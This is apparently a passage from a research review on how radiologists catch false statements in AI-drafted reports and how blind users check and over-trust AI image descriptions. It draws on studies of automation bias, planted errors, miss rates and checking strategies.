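The error rates in everyday photographs come from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and other models that companies have since replaced. Newer models may well read labels better, but they do not necessarily make fewer unsupported claims. In *VB* (2026), a test of whether models can judge what is visible in an image, GPT-4o scored 0.728, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.727) and higher than GPT-5 (0.625). GPT-5 abstained on 78 of 300 items, compared with 14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 2026 models that listed missing bicycle handlebars and kettle spouts as present show that later releases still fill gaps.

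Current apps have problems besides accuracy. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) covers a University of Maryland study, which found that Be My AI often gives long answers instead of the specific detail the user wants. The user then has to listen to more claims, or ask again, to get one useful fact.

There is less evidence on smart glasses, even though people already use them for the same tasks. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 25 of 86 people used Ray-Ban Meta glasses to identify products. The glasses ran on a version of Llama at the time. The Llama model in the photograph test was right about only 44% of the poor pictures, but it may not have been the same version, and Meta has since moved the glasses to Muse Spark, so the figure cannot be applied to the glasses people wear now.

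Smart glasses free the user's hands, but a moving head can blur the picture. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a research survey, cites work on how walking speed and camera set-up affect text recognition. The best available trial figure comes from LifeInsight, a wearable research prototype. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) reports that 13 blind and low-vision people each tried it in six everyday scenarios and that 63 of the 78 attempts succeeded. The other 15 did not necessarily fail because of false descriptions, since an assistant can also fail by giving no useful answer.

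## Do radiologists catch false statements in AI drafts?

Radiologists catch some of the false statements in AI drafts, but there is no good measure of how many. In experiments, wrong AI suggestions led many readers, especially inexperienced ones, to wrong answers. In most of those experiments, the AI gave a score or marked the image rather than writing text. Studies of written drafts have found that radiologists finish reports faster with them and make about as many errors as without them, or fewer. However, these studies either were small or did not count the false statements left in the finished reports.

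Overreliance means acting on a wrong AI output when a check was possible or called for. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. Another is lack of time, which can lead a radiologist to sign a draft unread at the end of a long shift even if they don't trust the model.

### Wrong scores on mammograms

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists wrongly believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

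| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were also much more likely than very experienced ones to follow a suggestion that was too high, the kind of error that most resembles an invented finding.

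Wrong suggestions were far more common in this experiment than in real use, and no patient depended on the answers. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) therefore takes the result as proof that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not as an estimate of how often it does so at work.

According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, the radiologists also never read the mammograms without suggestions. The gap of about 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If these readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own (an invented number), right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

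*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of X-ray reading, measured a baseline by having participants answer once before they saw the AI's decision and heat map. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after wrong feedback, or 9.6 points among students. The harm may have been smaller than in the mammography experiment partly because participants had already formed their own opinion, whereas a radiologist can see a draft report before forming one.

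### False marks on brain scans

A false mark on an image is more like a false sentence in a draft than a wrong score is, because a mark points to a particular thing in a particular place. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested marks from commercial software. Nine readers checked 20 MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each reader saw every scan once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart.

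Ten of the scans had at least one false mark. The false marks pointed to real structures, such as a loop in a vessel, so they were misreadings rather than fabrications. The table shows how often readers rated the falsely marked places as certainly free of an aneurysm.

| Readers (three in each group) | Without marks | With false marks |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
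| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The change in the middle group could be due to chance. At the same places, the residents recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the marks and nine times without them. But the software also helped the residents find every real aneurysm, compared with 69% without it.

The experiment probably encouraged readers to trust the software, since they first saw five examples of correct marks and then had to look at the marks before the plain images. The result for experts comes from only three people.

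Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. A false finding can therefore lead to another scan even when the radiologist thinks it is probably false. Drafts might create the same pressure if the hospital stores them, because a lawyer could later ask why the radiologist deleted a finding.

### False prompts and missed cancers

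*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which experienced readers resisted false AI prompts better than they compensated for missing ones. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with prompts from a commercial product. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 mammograms without cancer on which it had marked something suspicious.

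The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers the AI had missed. Their median specificity on the mammograms with false prompts (the share they correctly judged not to need further tests) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram with three false prompts. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it unaided, but only two did with the AI.

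A false prompt is like an invented finding in a draft, and a missing prompt is like an omission. On this evidence, a draft that omits a tumour is more dangerous than one that invents a tumour when the reader is experienced. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as seeing signs of "reduced search effort" where the AI had failed to highlight a cancer. However, the differences in eye movements were small, at 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without.

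Even after the gain in specificity, to 39%, the typical reader still wrongly wanted further tests for 61% of the women with false prompts. Everyone also read without AI first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of a second reading. If readers had become more reluctant to call women back the second time, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity risen, as they did.

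Wrong prompts are much rarer in ordinary screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists can therefore be vulnerable to individual AI errors and still do better with AI overall.

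### Which of these results apply to written drafts

The aneurysm marks did not sway experts, but wrong BI-RADS suggestions led very experienced radiologists to a wrong rating more than half the time. This may be because a mark is easier to check. A reader only has to look at the marked place, but has to judge the whole image again to check a BI-RADS category. Sánchez hypothesizes that ease of checking explains much of the difference between helpful and harmful AI advice.

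Some statements in a draft report are easier to check than others. A radiologist can check "small right apical pneumothorax" by looking at the top of the right lung. Checking "no pneumothorax" requires searching along the edges of both lungs, and checking a diagnosis in the impression may require interpreting the film again. To check "unchanged", the radiologist needs the earlier film. The experiments with marks and scores therefore give some idea of which false statements radiologists are likely to miss, but not how often they miss them.

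Written advice can mislead doctors too. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Half the physicians received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the other half. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show whether the training reduced the harm.

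Wrong advice can also mislead doctors when they believe a person wrote it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy whichever label it carried. Errors in a trainee's draft may therefore mislead the senior radiologist who checks it, much as errors in a model's draft might.

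AI advice can also change readers' confidence without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of radiology residents, some kept their rating of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output but changed how confident they were in that rating. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A draft that repeats a radiologist's mistake could have a similar effect and make a second look less likely.

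### Errors planted in drafts

In the pilot study *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) planted false statements in draft reports to test directly whether radiologists would catch them. One board-certified radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans, some with a draft and some with the usual template, which describes a normal chest until the radiologist changes it.

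GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the radiologists' original reports, so they were accurate apart from the errors the researchers added. Half the drafts contained one to three errors, including invented findings and omissions. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether true or false. An experienced radiologist then checked the finished reports for clinically significant errors.

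Reports that began as drafts contained an average of 0.27 such errors, compared with 0.38 for those that began as templates. That is about eight errors in 30 reports versus 11 in 29, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Median reporting time fell 24%, from 573 to 435 seconds.

The result is encouraging because planted errors did not make the finished reports worse than usual. But only about 15 of the 30 drafts contained planted errors, so the study could have missed even a large effect. It also doesn't report how many planted errors remained in the finished reports, so the eight errors may include both planted ones and the reader's own.

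Highlighting probably made invented findings easier to catch, since it drew attention to each one, but it could not do this for findings that the draft omitted. The accurate part of the drafts was also better than a real model's output would be. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

*RadMatch* gives an idea of how well radiologists find errors when that is their only task. In the study, four board-certified radiologists marked errors in reports that contained up to seven planted ones.

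| Errors planted in the report | Average number marked per reading |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

The radiologists raised few false alarms, but when a report had three or more planted errors, they missed some of them. They would probably notice fewer during a normal working day, when they have less time and other things to do.

The radiologists also judged 71% of the hallucinations to be clinically insignificant, although the researchers had intended every planted error to be significant. A falsely added finding, such as an old, healed fracture, is often harmless. Radiologists may therefore leave some false sentences in a draft because they consider the errors harmless, and a count of all remaining errors would overstate the danger to patients.

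### Readers who reject correct suggestions

Some readers make the opposite mistake and override an AI that is right. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of six residents and two medical students at University Hospital Aachen. Each reported on the same 35 intensive care chest X-rays three times, first by typing a report, then by filling in an empty template, and finally by correcting a template that an AI had filled in.

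The template listed findings such as fluid around the left lung, each graded from absent to severe. The AI was an image classifier that wrote no sentences, so it could not invent a conversation or an earlier scan. But the reader's task was like checking a draft, because the report was already filled in and a wrong entry stayed unless the reader changed it.

| Way of reporting | Agreement with six experts (kappa) | Time per X-ray |
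|---|---|---|
| Typed report | 0.58 | 88 seconds |
| Empty template | 0.60 | 37 seconds |
| Template filled in by the AI | 0.71 | 25 seconds |
| The AI alone | 0.81 | – |

Readers did better with the AI than without it, but they would have done better still if they had accepted every entry. Six of the eight said they had little trust in the AI, which the researchers had introduced as a "work in progress" that could make mistakes.

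General distrust is thus a poor defence against false statements, because it leads readers to remove true findings as well as some invented ones. The kappa scores combine the two effects, so they don't show what share of the AI's wrong entries the readers caught.

The eye tracker recorded how long readers looked at the X-ray itself. The less experienced half spent an average of 28.4 seconds on it when typing, 16.5 with the empty template and 8.8 with the AI's entries. The more experienced half spent 8.1, 6.1 and 6.5 seconds, differences that could be due to chance. The difference between the two templates could also be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the AI's entries made anyone spend less time looking at the X-ray.

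With either template, readers paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the heart and lungs, areas the template did not ask about. A template or draft can therefore influence where radiologists look, which matters because disease may lie in areas it does not mention.

### Accepting more drafts with practice

Five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with drafts from KARA-CXR, the earlier relative of AIRead, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The share of drafts they accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2% as they gained experience with the model, and their average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

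The rise could be harmless, since people who use a model for a while learn its style and stop correcting wording that makes no difference. It could also mean that the radiologists were checking less carefully. The shorter reading times are consistent with both explanations.

Radiologists left 68.9% of the drafts for normal films unchanged, but only 52.6% of those for abnormal films, where there was more to get wrong. The researchers say that the greater readiness to accept drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and they call for studies in real hospitals. Planting the same number of errors early and late in such a study would show whether radiologists become less vigilant.

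### Drafts in daily use at Northwestern

The best evidence from patient care comes from Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote with an AI draft to 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they had the model. Documentation was 15.5% faster with drafts. A control group without the model did not become faster over the same period.

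Huang and colleagues then had other radiologists rate 800 of the reports for clinical accuracy, without telling them which had started as drafts. The four-point scale separated errors in critical findings from lesser ones. A finding was critical if reporting it incorrectly would change the patient's immediate treatment. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Omissions were also about equally common in both, as was extraneous content, the category that should include fabrications.

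The radiologists often edited the model's drafts before signing them. Their edits amounted to 31% of the draft's word count in the median chest report and 63% in the median report on X-rays of other parts of the body. Many of these edits may have changed only the style.

Even so, 800 reviews are too few to reveal a moderate rise in rare errors. For example, drafts might raise the share of reports with a critical error from 3.0% to 4.6%, the rate expected if radiologists signed reports of MAIRA-X's quality without reading them. Reviewers would then expect to find 12 such reports among the 400 ordinary ones and 18 among the 400 that began as drafts. A difference of that size often arises by chance. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often, giving the same accuracy rating to only 61.4% of the reports.

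Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the notes that radiologists attach to a signed report to correct it. There were 17 in the reports written with drafts and 16 in the others. The similarity is reassuring, but both counts are very low. If 3.0% of reports contained a critical error, about 360 reports in each group would have had one. An addendum requires somebody to notice the error and decide to correct it, and readers have no obvious reason to check a false sentence that sounds plausible.

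The use of drafts was also not randomized. Radiologists opened a draft by choosing a template, so they may have used the model less often for difficult films. That would make drafts look somewhat better in the comparison than they are.

A separate part of the study shows that the model did report false pneumothoraces in daily use. Software searched the model's drafts for 97,651 X-ray studies and flagged 78 that described an unexpected pneumothorax in need of urgent attention. The radiologist's final report did not confirm a pneumothorax in 22 of the 78.

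These 22 cases cannot be counted as errors that radiologists caught, because only some of the radiologists had access to the drafts and none could see the flags. The method would also have missed the most worrying cases, because if a radiologist had kept a draft's invented pneumothorax in the final report, the study would have counted it as real.

### Studies of real drafts from 2026

Newer studies have tested drafts of CT reports, which take longer to write and cover more organs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, had six radiologists report on chest and abdominal scans with and without drafts from their model (unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Three had been licensed for less than five years and three for five to ten. Two senior colleagues graded the reports without knowing which had started as drafts.

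For chest scans, the drafts reduced writing time by 28.5% for the junior group and 30.7% for the other group. For abdominal scans, the reductions were only 16.1% and 6.1%, but the graders' scores rose by about 11% for completeness and almost 9% for accuracy. Wang and colleagues think checking the additional findings in the abdominal drafts took up some of the time saved.

In one case, the model missed a small pouch in the windpipe and the unaided radiologist missed a tiny nodule in the lung. The report they produced together included nearly all the abnormalities. The rise in accuracy suggests that few serious invented findings remained in the final reports, since graders should have marked reports down for them. But the study does not separately count false statements in the drafts or the final reports, so the share that radiologists removed is unknown.

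*AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in the largest evaluation, of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, radiologists made significantly fewer major errors when they drafted reports with Aidoc's First Read. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Generative AI in Radiology* (2026), the physician Nina Kottler discusses research in which AI drafts for CT scans and X-rays helped radiologists detect more and work faster.

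These are good reasons to expect drafts to benefit patients on average. But the total number of errors can fall even if drafts introduce new ones. In another example with invented numbers, if drafts prevented 30 missed findings in 1,000 reports but added ten false statements that radiologists overlooked, the total would fall by 20, but the patients whose reports contained the false statements would be worse off than without the drafts.

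### How many errors would remain

The number of errors left after checking depends on the quality of the drafts as well as on the radiologists:

reports with a remaining error = number of drafts × share with an error × share of those errors that radiologists miss

At the Mayo Clinic, reviewers found a critical error in 4.6% of their reviews of MAIRA-X's reports and 3.0% of their reviews of the original reports. At the first rate, 46 of 1,000 drafts would contain a critical error. If radiologists missed the error in 30% of those drafts, about 14 would still contain one (1,000 × 0.046 × 0.30 = 13.8), compared with 30 in 1,000 reports written without the model. The table also covers other miss rates and the lower error rates found when three senior radiologists re-examined the flagged reports.

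| Per 1,000 reports | Using all reviews (4.6% and 3.0%) | Using the senior majority (3.1% and 1.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, unchecked | 46 | 31 |
| Drafts, 60% of errors missed | 28 | 19 |
| Drafts, 30% of errors missed | 14 | 9 |
| Drafts, 10% of errors missed | 5 | 3 |
| Radiologists' own reports | 30 | 12 |

The calculation assumes that each faulty draft has one critical error, that radiologists introduce no errors when they edit, and that the Mayo rates apply to other hospitals. The miss rates are illustrative. The two higher ones are close to those in the eye-tracking study of mammograms, where the median reader missed 29% of the selected cancers without AI and 61% when using AI that had missed them.

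Whether poorly checked drafts are safer than reports written without the model depends on how errors in the same reports are counted. With the rates from all reviews, drafts would lose their advantage only if radiologists missed more than 65% of the errors (3.0 ÷ 4.6), so even careless checking gives better results than no drafts. With the senior radiologists' rates, the limit is 39% (1.2 ÷ 3.1), so a miss rate of 60% would leave patients worse off.

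The assumption that editing introduces no errors is probably too generous, because the Aachen readers often made correct entries wrong. If radiologists introduced errors into 1% of the 954 good drafts, about ten more reports per 1,000 would be faulty. At a miss rate of 60%, there would then be 37 faulty reports instead of 28, which is more than the 30 among reports written without the model.

Miss rates may also be higher for faulty drafts than for films in general, because films that a model misreads are often hard for people to read too. The 46 faulty drafts include omissions, which experienced readers may find harder to catch than invented findings.

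The weaker the model, the larger the share of its errors radiologists need to catch. In the Seoul study, graders gave the worst grade to 43.0% of Lingshu's reports and 13.9% of the radiologists'. Dividing the second figure by the first, as before, gives 32%, although this grade is not the same as the Mayo Clinic's critical error. Radiologists who missed more than 32% of Lingshu's serious errors would do better to write the reports themselves.

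## How do blind users check a description, and when do they trust it too far?

Blind users check a description against what they can touch, hear or remember, take another photograph, try a second app, or ask a sighted person. In interviews, most say they are sceptical of AI and avoid relying on it for anything dangerous. But in one experiment, the 12 participants caught only about half of an app's errors and felt certain about most of the wrong answers they accepted. The riskiest errors are plausible misreadings of small print, such as a wrong medicine dose, because users can't detect them by touch or sound.

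Blind people often have no way to check a description, or can check it only by finding a sighted helper, so acting on a wrong one may be a reasonable risk rather than a lapse of attention. An app that gets a shirt's colour right four times out of five is worth using if the only alternative is to pick at random. A radiologist who signs a draft report without reading it, by contrast, has skipped an available check.

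Where a check exists, skipping it makes sense when

chance of an error × harm from the error < cost of the check

This assumes that the check would reveal any error. Suppose an app reads a cooking time wrongly in 10% of cases, and a spoiled meal is as bad as losing 30 minutes. The expected loss is three minutes, so a five-minute call to a volunteer is not worth it. If a wrong medicine dose is as bad as losing 30 days, the same call is worth making even when the chance of an error is only one in 1,000, because the expected loss is then 43 minutes. (All these numbers are invented.)

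People can act on a tool's descriptions without trusting it, as suggested by the title of a focus-group study of 20 disabled people, *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). They rely on it too much when they underestimate how likely an error is or how much harm it could do.

### How people check

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people in autumn 2023 for *Misfitting With AI*. All but one were totally blind or could perceive only light. Everyone used Seeing AI, and seven had tried the newer Be My AI.

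Many of the errors participants described involved the layout of a page. Seeing AI mixed lines of a brownie recipe with the nutrition facts on the same box, and it skipped the blanks and tick boxes on forms. It also read "10/01" as a deadline of 1 October instead of 10 January, and described a Cambodian dancer on a T-shirt as an animal. In a bar that one participant knew well, Be My AI listed brands the bar did not sell.

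Touch and sound are the easiest checks. One participant could tell tins of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them. Another heard that a package was possibly an ice pop, but felt corn on the cob through the wrapping. A third rejected "light blue" as the color of a shirt because the material felt like that of the lavender one. These checks work only for objects that people can handle and already know. Hong and Kacorri (2024) note in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* that touch and smell are little help with distant objects or whole scenes.

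Users also catch many errors through memory and context. Regular users hear "dot corn" in a web address and know that it means "dot com". A participant in *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a wrong measurement through knowledge of the subject. But expectations can also lead users to doubt a true description. One participant in the study by Alharbi and colleagues doubted that there was a vending machine in a school staff room because they had never come across one in such a room. A coworker confirmed that it was there.

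Some people test an answer by acting on it when a mistake would do no harm. Be My AI read an extension number from an office phone for one participant, who called it before giving it to family members and reached the school counsellor.

Checking with a second app can show that a description may be wrong without showing what is right. When two apps disagreed about whether an object in a room was a clock or a hat, the participant could not tell whether it was either. Two apps may also share a mistake if they run on the same company's model, and a second photograph taken in the same poor light may produce the same error. Asking the same question again can catch random errors, but not ones the model makes consistently. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of 11 blind people using Be My AI, one participant asked about colours several times and trusted an answer that stayed the same.

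Users can also question the app, with mixed results. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant in *Say It My Way* asked whether the price on the label was $69.99, and the app then gave the correct price. It may have read the label again or just repeated the participant's figure. In the interviews by Alharbi and colleagues, the app kept calling a white cane a hiking pole even after its owner asked whether it was a cane.

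Asking for evidence worked better in one case. In *I look at it as the king of knowledge* (Adnin and Das, 2024), a participant told Be My AI to prove that a dog was a guide dog. The dog wore no harness, and Be My AI replied that it had assumed so because a man in the photograph was carrying a white cane.

### What a check costs

A sighted person can settle most of these questions, but help takes time and may expose private information. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study asked their father where to point the camera at a utility bill so that the app would read the amount due without capturing the account number. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 40 of 86 people preferred human help when data privacy mattered most, although many chose AI to avoid embarrassment. One respondent called the choice a "catch-22", because a company may store the photograph and a person may copy down what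 it shows. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (Sharma, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same conflict between gaining independence and risking privacy.

Nearly half of the 86 people Garg and colleagues surveyed said that getting an answer from their usual tool took two to four minutes, and 54 usually needed two or three photographs. Repeating the process in another app to check the answer could double the time. More than half said they rarely, very rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

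Asking for help can also defeat the purpose of using the app. Most of the people Hong and Kacorri interviewed preferred to look for errors themselves, and some of those Adnin and Das interviewed trusted Be My AI partly because they valued not having to ask anyone.

### How many errors people catch

Hong and Kacorri measured how well blind people detect errors by sending 15 packaged products to the homes of 12 blind people, four of whom were legally blind with some remaining sight. The products included cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, two flavours of sparkling water, crisps, spices and chicken broth. Participants photographed each product with an app that returned either a name or "Don't know", then judged whether the name was right and said how certain they were. Everyone went through the set twice.

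The app was wrong in 24% of trials, or about seven times per person. Participants caught an average of 49% of the errors. They did well when the named product and the real one felt different, such as broth and diced tomatoes, but had no physical cue when the two cans were the same size and weight. One participant noticed an error only when the app reported the same flavour for a second can of sparkling water as for the first.

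The participants' certainty did little to distinguish correct names from wrong ones. They were certain or very certain in 90% of the trials where they accepted a correct name, and in 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one. On these figures, about one in seven of the names they accepted with certainty was wrong. Unlike the readers in Aachen who overrode an AI that was often right, they seldom rejected a correct name, averaging fewer than one each in 30 trials.

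Participants did not catch more errors when they went through the products again. They caught 51% the first time and 46% the second, a difference that could be due to chance. They decided faster the second time but felt less certain, partly because the app sometimes gave the same product a different name.

Eight of the 12 nevertheless disagreed that errors were hard to identify. In interviews before the experiment, participants described 20 cases of using a particular app regularly, and in nine of those cases they never checked its output. Some trusted the app, and others thought they would notice a mistake.

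The 49% detection rate is specific to this experiment. Several products felt nearly identical, which made errors harder to detect than in much of daily life. The app also gave only a name, whereas a modern description includes more details that users can compare with what they know. But participants knew which 15 products they had and were looking for errors, which made detection easier. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can miss many errors while feeling sure of their judgement.

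### What users think the tools do

To decide whether to check a description, users need some idea of how likely an error is, which depends partly on how they think the tool works. Adnin and Das interviewed 19 blind users of chatbots and Be My AI in early 2024. Most thought chatbots looked up answers on the internet, including some who used ChatGPT 3.5, which could not. Others imagined a huge database, and one of them regarded ChatGPT as "the king of knowledge". Only four described the tools as machines that generate likely words, and all four had programming experience or a partner in the technology industry.

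Sighted users have similar misconceptions, but poor accessibility caused another. ChatGPT's buttons for rating an answer had no labels that a screen reader could announce, so many participants did not know the buttons existed. They typed corrections into the chat instead and assumed these would improve later answers.

These beliefs were mainly about text chatbots, but *Say It My Way* found a similar belief about photographs. One participant assumed the app would report only what was on a package. Someone who believes this has little reason to check a clearly stated dose.

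All 19 people in Adnin and Das's study first suspected the photograph when a description was wrong. The researchers had given them a picture of a man with a white cane in his right hand and a dog's lead in his left, and Be My AI swapped the two. One participant wondered whether the upload had reversed the picture, but it had not. Suspecting the photograph is often sensible, since blur and poor framing cause many errors, but a better photograph won't correct a mistake that has nothing to do with image quality.

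Experience can also make people too confident, because an unnoticed error feels like a correct answer. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) describes an earlier study in which users trusted a description app more over time and began using it for medical records. Several people told Adnin and Das that ChatGPT was right at least 90% of the time on general points. In the diary study, nearly half of GPT-4o's answers about text contained false information, so that estimate would be far too high for small print.

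### Detailed and confident wording

Even participants who doubted chatbots tended to trust Be My AI's descriptions, partly because the descriptions were so detailed. Adnin and Das argue that rich detail gives people better access to images but also makes false statements easier to believe. This is plausible because a person who describes something in exact detail has usually seen it, which is not true of a model. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed worried that users would take information more seriously if it sounded human.

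Experiments give only indirect support for the idea that fluent wording makes blind people trust descriptions too much. Hong and Kacorri cite a 2017 study by MacLeod and colleagues in which blind people put too much trust in automatic captions for social media pictures, even when the captions were wrong and made no sense. The study does not show that fluent wording was the reason. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research on ImageExplorer, a system that lets people explore an image by touch in several layers. Blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they used it than when they read AI captions. The two methods differ in the whole way people explore a picture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording either.

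Other studies did test wording, but apparently with sighted people. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) summarises research in which a confident tone raised trust, even in wrong answers, and hedging lowered trust. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged moves in a board game with help from an AI. They accepted wrong moves about 21 percentage points less often when the AI hedged its description of the board than when it described it plainly. The difference was only just statistically significant.

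In another version, labelled "self-hedged", the AI seemed about as unsure as it did with the first set of hedges, but people accepted wrong moves almost 14 percentage points more often. Hedges probably help most when they mark the details that are actually doubtful.

None of these experiments gave blind participants the same false claim in both a plain and a confident wording. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) measured how reliable descriptions seemed to blind people, but it compared single descriptions with sets that showed how several descriptions differed. It is therefore unknown how much wording affects blind users.

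### Which tasks are dangerous

Adnin and Das found that four things influenced whether people checked an answer: what they would use it for, how much was at stake, how easily they could verify it, and how believable it sounded. The table sorts some common tasks by how easily the answer can be checked and the likely harm if it is wrong.

| Task | Check without sight | Likely harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
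| Telling tins of food apart | Shaking or opening them | The wrong ingredient |
| Colour of a shirt | The feel of the fabric, if the shirt is familiar | Embarrassment |
| Cooking time | Smell and texture during cooking | A spoiled meal, occasionally food poisoning |
| Allergens in packaged food | Seldom any before eating | A severe allergic reaction |
| Medicine dose | None from ordinary print, but a pharmacist or talking label can help | Serious illness or death |
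| Crossing a street | The sound of traffic, a cane or a guide dog | Serious injury or death |

When little is at stake, it is reasonable for users to rely on a description they can't check. One participant in *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) sorted photographs with AI and did not mind if it mistook a palm for another kind of tree. But the stakes depend on the person. Confusing Coca-Cola with Diet Coke is trivial for most people but not for someone with diabetes.

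The evidence suggests that medicine doses and allergens are the most dangerous things to check with AI, because an error can do serious harm, a wrong answer can sound normal, and the only good check may be another person. Participants in *Say It My Way* checked AI readings of printed text less often than descriptions or locations, and generally accepted them if they matched their expectations. For text such as medicine labels and medical reports, however, they preferred a sighted person or several AI tools. But many of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed rely mainly on AI for medicine labels, and 32 of the 86 said the same about allergens. A talking label, which stores the prescription on a radio tag, avoids the need to photograph the print.

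*From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, names crossing signals and medicine doses as cases where a false answer can cause physical harm. Users seem more careful on the street. One participant in *Say It My Way* would not use Be My AI there because it would distract her from her surroundings, which could be dangerous even if every answer were correct. Another avoided navigating with it at night. *Når generativ AI fejler*, a Danish master's thesis by Paasch (2025), found that six Be My AI users' trust varied with the function, the situation and the possible consequences.

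Interviews show which checks people know and what they worry about, but not how often they check or how many errors they miss. People may also remember their caution better than the times they accepted an answer without thinking. Most participants were experienced users. A woman in *Say It My Way* who was new to such apps said she had no problem trusting AI, so beginners may be at greater risk. Alharbi and colleagues had only one participant over 65. Most of the errors they recorded came from older software, whose garbled output was often easier to recognise than a fluent mistake.

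### Who should have to check

Tang and colleagues object to treating blind people's trust as the problem. They argue that distrust of AI has become more common than excessive trust as people have learned its limits. The 20 blind people they interviewed expected both AI and sighted helpers to make errors, and worked around those errors. One said that about half the links Gemini gave him were wrong or dead, but that its answers gave him good keywords for a web search.

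Tang and colleagues are right that blind users are often sceptical, but a sceptical user can still miss a particular error. A blind researcher on their own team tested Be My AI on a radiator's control panel by switching the buttons on and off, rewording his questions and comparing the answers. He learned only when he checked with his partner that the app had been getting details wrong, for example by calling the power button green when it was not lit.

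Alharbi and colleagues draw on disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson's idea of "misfitting", a mismatch between a person and their surroundings. A wheelchair user, for example, fits a building with a lift but misfits one with only stairs. Similarly, developers train most vision systems on photographs taken by sighted people, so blind people have to adapt their own photographs and catch the resulting errors. Alharbi and colleagues admire the skill this takes but question whether blind people should have to do the work.

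One of their participants did not care why an AI made biased mistakes and wanted the developers to "make it right". Another said that giving feedback took a lot of mental energy and that companies should pay for it. Alharbi and colleagues propose paid audits in which disabled people look for errors. One person in the survey by Garg and colleagues complained that apps report a poor photograph without explaining how to fix it, which is little use to someone blind since birth.

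Designers can take on more of the work of checking descriptions. *From White Canes to Edge AI* lists proposals that assistants stick to visible facts, say when an image is too dark or blurred to answer a question, and hand over to a person when a task is beyond them. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues divide the responsibility among the people who train models, the people who build apps, and users.

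Users still have a role in checking descriptions because they know what they will do with the answer. They differ on whether a confidence score would help. One participant in the study by Alharbi and colleagues wanted a score to know when to find a human reader. Another doubted that it could mean anything, since the app has no correct version of the document to compare its reading with. A third didn't want the extra information.

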